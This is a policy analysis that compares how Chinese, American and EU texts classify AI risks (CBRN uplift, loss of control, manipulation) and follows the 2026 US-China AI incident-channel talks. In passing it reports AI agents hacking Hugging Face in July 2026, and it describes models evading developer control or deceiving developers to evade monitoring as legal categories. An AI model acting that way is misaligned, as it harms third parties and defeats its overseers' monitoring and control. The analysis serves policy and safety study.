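California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The legislators defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

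- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item is loss of control, worded almost as it is in the Code. The law also counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring as safety incidents, which developers must report. Including SB 53 in the American column would change the loss-of-control cell from "absent" to "named" and make the row a strict three-way match.

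The agents row changes too, because SB 53 covers serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. That is narrower than TC260's four kinds of agent risk, but it counts as a match under the loose rule. The strict count rises from three to four and the loose count from six to eight. Only the political content and social order category remains unmatched.

SB 53's place in the column is doubtful. It is a binding law that applies to several of the world's leading developers, so it is a better guide to what American companies must do than a voluntary federal profile. But California can't sign an agreement with China or the EU. Including SB 53 makes sense for a technical standard that companies will follow, but for talks between governments it is better to record it in a separate column and treat the federal cell as empty.

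### How the coding choices change the count

| Choice | Strict matches | Loose matches |
|---|---|---|
| Table as above | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Two combined rows split | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| SB 53 admitted to the US column | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Whole AI Act admitted to the EU column | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SB 53 and the whole AI Act both admitted | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The strict count can double, from three to six, without a word changing in any of the documents.

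"Manipulation and false information" is a strict match partly because the row is broad. The Chinese cell relies on hallucination, which is a technical fault, while the European cell relies on harmful manipulation, which people do with a model. If the row were split in two, false output would be only a loose match, because the Code mentions hallucination only as a property of models. Manipulation could still be a strict match, but only through another Chinese entry from 2024, on "cognitive warfare". TC260's version 3.0 does mention manipulation, but under embodied AI, where it means a robot companion exploiting someone's emotional dependence.

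The three texts also overlap less on jobs than on the environment, which all of them at least mention. China Daily's interview with Wen confirms that version 2.0 covered employment, but NIST refers to "labor markets" only in passing, as an example of an effect beyond any single system. The Code's examples include economic security, but not employment. The loose match in the original row therefore applies only to the environment.

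Broader rows can also reduce the number of matches. The MIT repository puts cyberattacks and CBRN weapons in one subdomain, and a table that did the same would have two strict matches in eight rows instead of three in nine.

Half of the six loose matches depend on a passing mention in the European Code. Those mentions still have some practical effect on companies that sign the Code, whereas a passing reference in NIST's introduction places no requirements on anyone. It would be reasonable to count the European mentions and ignore NIST's, and doing so would not change the result in this table.

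**Company frameworks.** Most leading American developers publish policies on severe risks. Some of the categories in these policies may come from Europe, which is a problem for using them to fill the empty American cells. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model policy by an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the third draft of the EU Code. A later version (METR, 2025) uses the same four main risks as the final Code. If a developer adopts such a policy to comply with European rules, coding it as American evidence counts the European list twice.

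Joint pledges avoid this problem but add little. *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a commitment that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls and oversight, external audits and supervision by company boards, and mainly covers risks such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Both of those rows are already strict matches. Wang and Wu criticize the pledge for not dealing with jobs or the distribution of income.

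The crosswalk uses only the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also covers only those models. This makes the EU look less concerned about discrimination and privacy than it is. Elsewhere in the Act, Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 5 bans building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping. If these numbered provisions count as named categories, the discrimination and privacy rows both become strict matches.

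TC260 and NIST both cover products as well as models, so including the whole Act is fairer for a general comparison. The narrower column is better for talks about the most advanced models, where the rules for hiring software are irrelevant. Either is defensible as long as the table states which one it uses.

### Risks on one side only

The clearest Chinese example is social order. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that generated content could threaten "ideological security" and, in a separate entry, that AI might unsettle the traditional social order by changing how people think about work, having children and education. TC260 also treated information content as a risk in version 2.0. In version 3.0, the "illegal information" it warns of can likewise include political speech that is lawful in the US and the EU.

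NIST's nearest category to the Chinese one covers content that incites violence or radicalises people, and the EU's nearest example is harm to democratic processes. A broad enough row, such as "harm to society from content", would make all three lists match, but it would be useless to a negotiator because the governments want to protect different things.

Two further Chinese concerns are about the balance of power between countries. One is the complaint about export controls in the supply-chain entry. The other is TC260's warning, in the cybersecurity category, that uneven AI development will upset the balance of capabilities in cyberspace. NIST also has a supply-chain category, but it covers whether a component is trustworthy, not whether a foreign government will block its sale.

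The EU Code's examples include concentration of power and the welfare of non-human beings. Neither is among NIST's twelve risks or in TC260's 2024 list. Both are only examples, and the Code doesn't require a separate assessment of either.

None of these gaps proves indifference to the missing risk. For example, intellectual property, one of NIST's twelve risks, is not among the Code's four, but the Code has a chapter on copyright.

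Matching the official lists can also miss common ground. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and that his Treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. A comparison of the lists would not have shown that the two leaders could agree on military decisions, because the AI Act excludes military systems and none of NIST's twelve categories is about military use.

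## Checking whether a match is an agreement

If the crosswalk marks a risk as named in all three columns, each text has an entry on the subject, but the entries may not agree. They may use the same word for different things, describe different harms, or lead to duties so different that a developer could not satisfy two governments with one test. It makes sense to check the name first, then the meaning, then what each text requires in practice, because looking up a word takes minutes and comparing legal duties can take days.

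### Match in name

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists mostly use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against hostile people, so translators from Chinese have to choose each time. The same word appears in the names of TC260 (a committee on "cybersecurity"), its AI "Safety" Governance Framework and its 2024 "Basic Security Requirements" for generative AI services. The English titles can mislead, because the "Safety" framework also covers hackers and the "Security" requirements are largely about what a chatbot may say.

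Even an official translation can mislead. The English contents page of Framework 3.0 translates *yansheng* as both "secondary" and "derivative", so a reader could count one class of risk twice, or think that TC260 considers effects on jobs and ethics less important. Anyone comparing the lists can avoid these mistakes by putting the original term in the table cell and using the clause itself to decide whether the harm comes from an accident or an attacker.

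"Systemic risk" means different things in EU law and in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), even though both texts are in English. EU legislators use the term only for risks from the most capable models. The report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for some thirty governments, uses it for broad effects on society, such as lost jobs, market concentration and environmental damage. The report puts all four of the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice in other categories. It classes biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation of public opinion as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. A comparison table that matched the two "systemic" headings would therefore be wrong in every row.

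Different labels can also hide a match. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, and Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" with the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The two names probably refer to the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. If American officials began to use it that way, the Chinese text would cover an accident with an ordinary model but the American one would not.

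### Match in meaning

In the crosswalk, the three texts were closest on CBRN weapons. But in documents from 2024 and earlier, Siddiqui and colleagues found two quite different ideas of the danger. A Chinese evaluator had filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", where the harm is the forbidden answer itself. In American texts, the harm was what specialists call "uplift", the amount AI adds to a person's ability to build a weapon.

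Each idea needs its own test. To look for forbidden answers, an evaluator puts a fixed set of questions to the model and counts the refusals. To measure uplift, the evaluator needs people. One group works with the model and another with only a search engine, both attempt the same task (a harmless stand-in for part of the work of making a weapon), and the evaluator compares the results:

uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed without it

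The content and uplift tests can give opposite results for the same model. A model that recites a textbook passage on the toxicity of a nerve agent may fail the content test, but its uplift is about zero because anyone can read the textbook. Another model might refuse every question that names a nerve agent, but help users fix a failing chemical reaction described in neutral terms. That model passes the content test. If it raises the share of people who succeed from 10 to 30 per cent (invented figures), its uplift is 20 percentage points, which would worry weapons experts.

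The remedies also differ. A developer can filter forbidden answers, but if the problem is uplift, it may have to guard the model against theft or decide not to release it. This difference matters particularly for open models, because users can remove the safeguards. A high refusal rate at release is then weak evidence of how the model will behave once users have modified it.

TC260's framework now describes the weapons risk in terms of what AI enables non-experts to do, so the row passes the check on meaning. But the tests that Chinese developers have to pass still reflect the older idea.

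### Match in practice

This table compares what a developer has to do about CBRN weapons under each set of rules.

| | China: generative AI rules and TC260's Basic Security Requirements | US: NIST's Generative AI Profile | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | How often the service gives or refuses forbidden content | Nothing compulsory | Catastrophic risk, by methods and thresholds the developer chooses | What the model could help an attacker do, against risk levels the developer sets in advance |
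| What to report at release | A security assessment, to the internet regulator | Nothing compulsory | A summary of the results, to the public | A detailed report, to the Commission's AI Office |
| When to report an incident | Under general cybersecurity rules, not rules about weapons | Nothing compulsory | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

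The Chinese requirements set the most precise numbers. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, covering 31 kinds of unsafe content. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should. But none of the 31 kinds is specifically about CBRN weapons. A request for a nerve-agent recipe would have to go under a broader heading, such as terrorism, an approach that Siddiqui and colleagues noticed.

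The Code requires evaluators to try to draw out the model's full abilities, including what a determined attacker could get from it, so a high refusal rate isn't enough. SB 53 lets the developer choose the test. One thorough evaluation could therefore serve for both California and the EU, but it would not replace the Chinese question sets, and the AI Office would learn little about uplift from the Chinese results. The lists of all three governments match on CBRN weapons in name and meaning, but only the EU and one American state match in practice.

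Outside government, some Chinese researchers already test for dangerous abilities in much the same way as Western developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, all of which the Code also covers. For each risk, developers set "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

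The laboratory then applied the method to a range of Chinese and Western models. For biological and chemical risks, it tested whether models knew dangerous facts and could find mistakes in laboratory protocols. These tests are cheaper than the trials with people that they replace, and they measure a model's ability rather than its obedience. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

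This match is good evidence that a shared test is technically possible, but much weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions, because the framework is not government policy and neither organisation can impose it on Chinese companies. The similarity is probably also partly due to borrowing, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks well before. Borrowing wouldn't be a problem for a standards body, but it would mean that the Chinese framework isn't independent support for the same list of risks.

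The contacts behind this convergence go back some years. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They also describe a statement in which scientists meeting in Beijing set "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators.

### The talks of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it was part of their regular trade consultations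 (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

After the Washington summit that week, both governments announced that they would hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Both announcements mention only "risks and benefits" and name no specific risk, so they can't confirm any row of the crosswalk.

Besides serious incidents, Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither of those topics. The two governments also hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert.

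An incident from July 2026 shows why the second of these gaps matters. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Code of Practice requires developers to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days. Under SB 53, unless someone died or was injured, the developer would probably have to report the hack only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. American officials might regard such a hack as a company's problem, while Chinese officials might want to know at once, in case the agents' next target was in China.

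The danger is greatest when an incident looks like an attack. A group of American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with nuclear command or began a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

The EU was not a party to any of this. Neither announcement connects the channel to the incident reports that developers send to the AI Office, so the EU could learn of a serious failure and have no agreed way to tell China. China doesn't want the dialogue to replace wider talks. Two days after the announcements, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental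 dialogue* (2026).

In October 2026, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary proposing an agenda close to the subject of the crosswalk. It first proposes that China and the US work out common classes and grades of AI risk, arguing that if they can't agree on what counts as a "major risk", they can't coordinate anything that depends on it. It then proposes that they settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The commentary also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could move first because Washington may be slow.

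Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they hadn't defined the "minimum guardrails" they both wanted, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions also bars AI from acting on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

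The Chinese account of the meeting is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for better communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. "Human control" and "a human involved in military decisions" would fail the check on meaning, because a government could keep an officer in charge of every missile launch and still lose control of a model in a commercial data centre. Bessent's account is not a joint text, though the military agreement may well be real. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Xi and President Biden had already agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons.

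On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published an account of any such dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Do shared categories lead to cooperation?

Optimists argue that the two governments don't need to trust each other, only to recognise that the same accident could hurt both. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the alert system rests on such "shared vulnerabilities". In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that the leaders could make room for cooperation just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

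During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, and in 1987 they agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses these centres as a model for the AI channel. But treaties specified what each side had to report through the centres, such as missile launches, and the AI channel has no such list. Missile launches are also easy to recognise, whereas a company may need weeks to work out why its agents broke into another system.

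Sceptics can also point to failures on other lines of communication between Washington and Beijing. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun proposes naming the contacts, classifying incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures in advance. That seems right, but no procedure can force an official to answer the phone during a crisis.

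The dispute over distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) is a more direct obstacle. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", probably with their government's knowledge. China's government called the accusation groundless. A government that suspects theft has good reason to avoid describing how its companies' models fail, because doing so may reveal what the models can do.

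So far, though, the dispute has not stopped the talks. The New York meeting took place twelve days after the accusation, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved. The mistrust is more likely to limit what the two sides tell each other. But one side could alert the other that an AI system is out of control, and that nobody ordered an attack, without revealing any technical secrets.

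This is why some optimists favour narrow topics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the countries start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he too warned that distrust could get in the way. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that governments could begin by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons and then develop ways to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His proposal would start with the risk on which the official definitions are closest.

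Narrow topics can still become part of larger bargains. The first dialogue took place within trade talks, and Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. Either government could hold back on AI safety to gain something on chips or tariffs. Developers will also usually know about an incident before their governments do, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. Governments can at least pass laws requiring developers to report incidents, as the EU and California have begun to do.

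A more basic objection is that governments wrote these lists for domestic audiences. TC260 and NIST advise companies, and neither negotiates treaties. Siddiqui and colleagues chose such documents and excluded international declarations because they wanted to know each country's own priorities. The overlap is therefore evidence about domestic regulation, not about what China or the US would concede to a rival.

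A government gives up little by signing a declaration. China, the United States and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, but three years later they still have no common test for either risk. A government does give something up when it imposes a duty on domestic companies, so such a duty is better evidence of real concern than a signature. This argument applies to the EU's rules on systemic risk and to China's content rules, but hardly at all to a voluntary profile from NIST.

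As the sceptics say, shared categories don't predict cooperation. Privacy is on all three lists but has produced no joint project, while the two presidents reportedly agreed on military decisions, which the lists barely mention. Shared categories become useful once governments have decided to cooperate, because an incident channel needs an agreed list of what to report. The negotiators could draft that list from the Code's serious incidents and SB 53's safety incidents, which are already in legal language. They could then use TC260's principles for grading risks to decide which incidents are serious enough for an alert.
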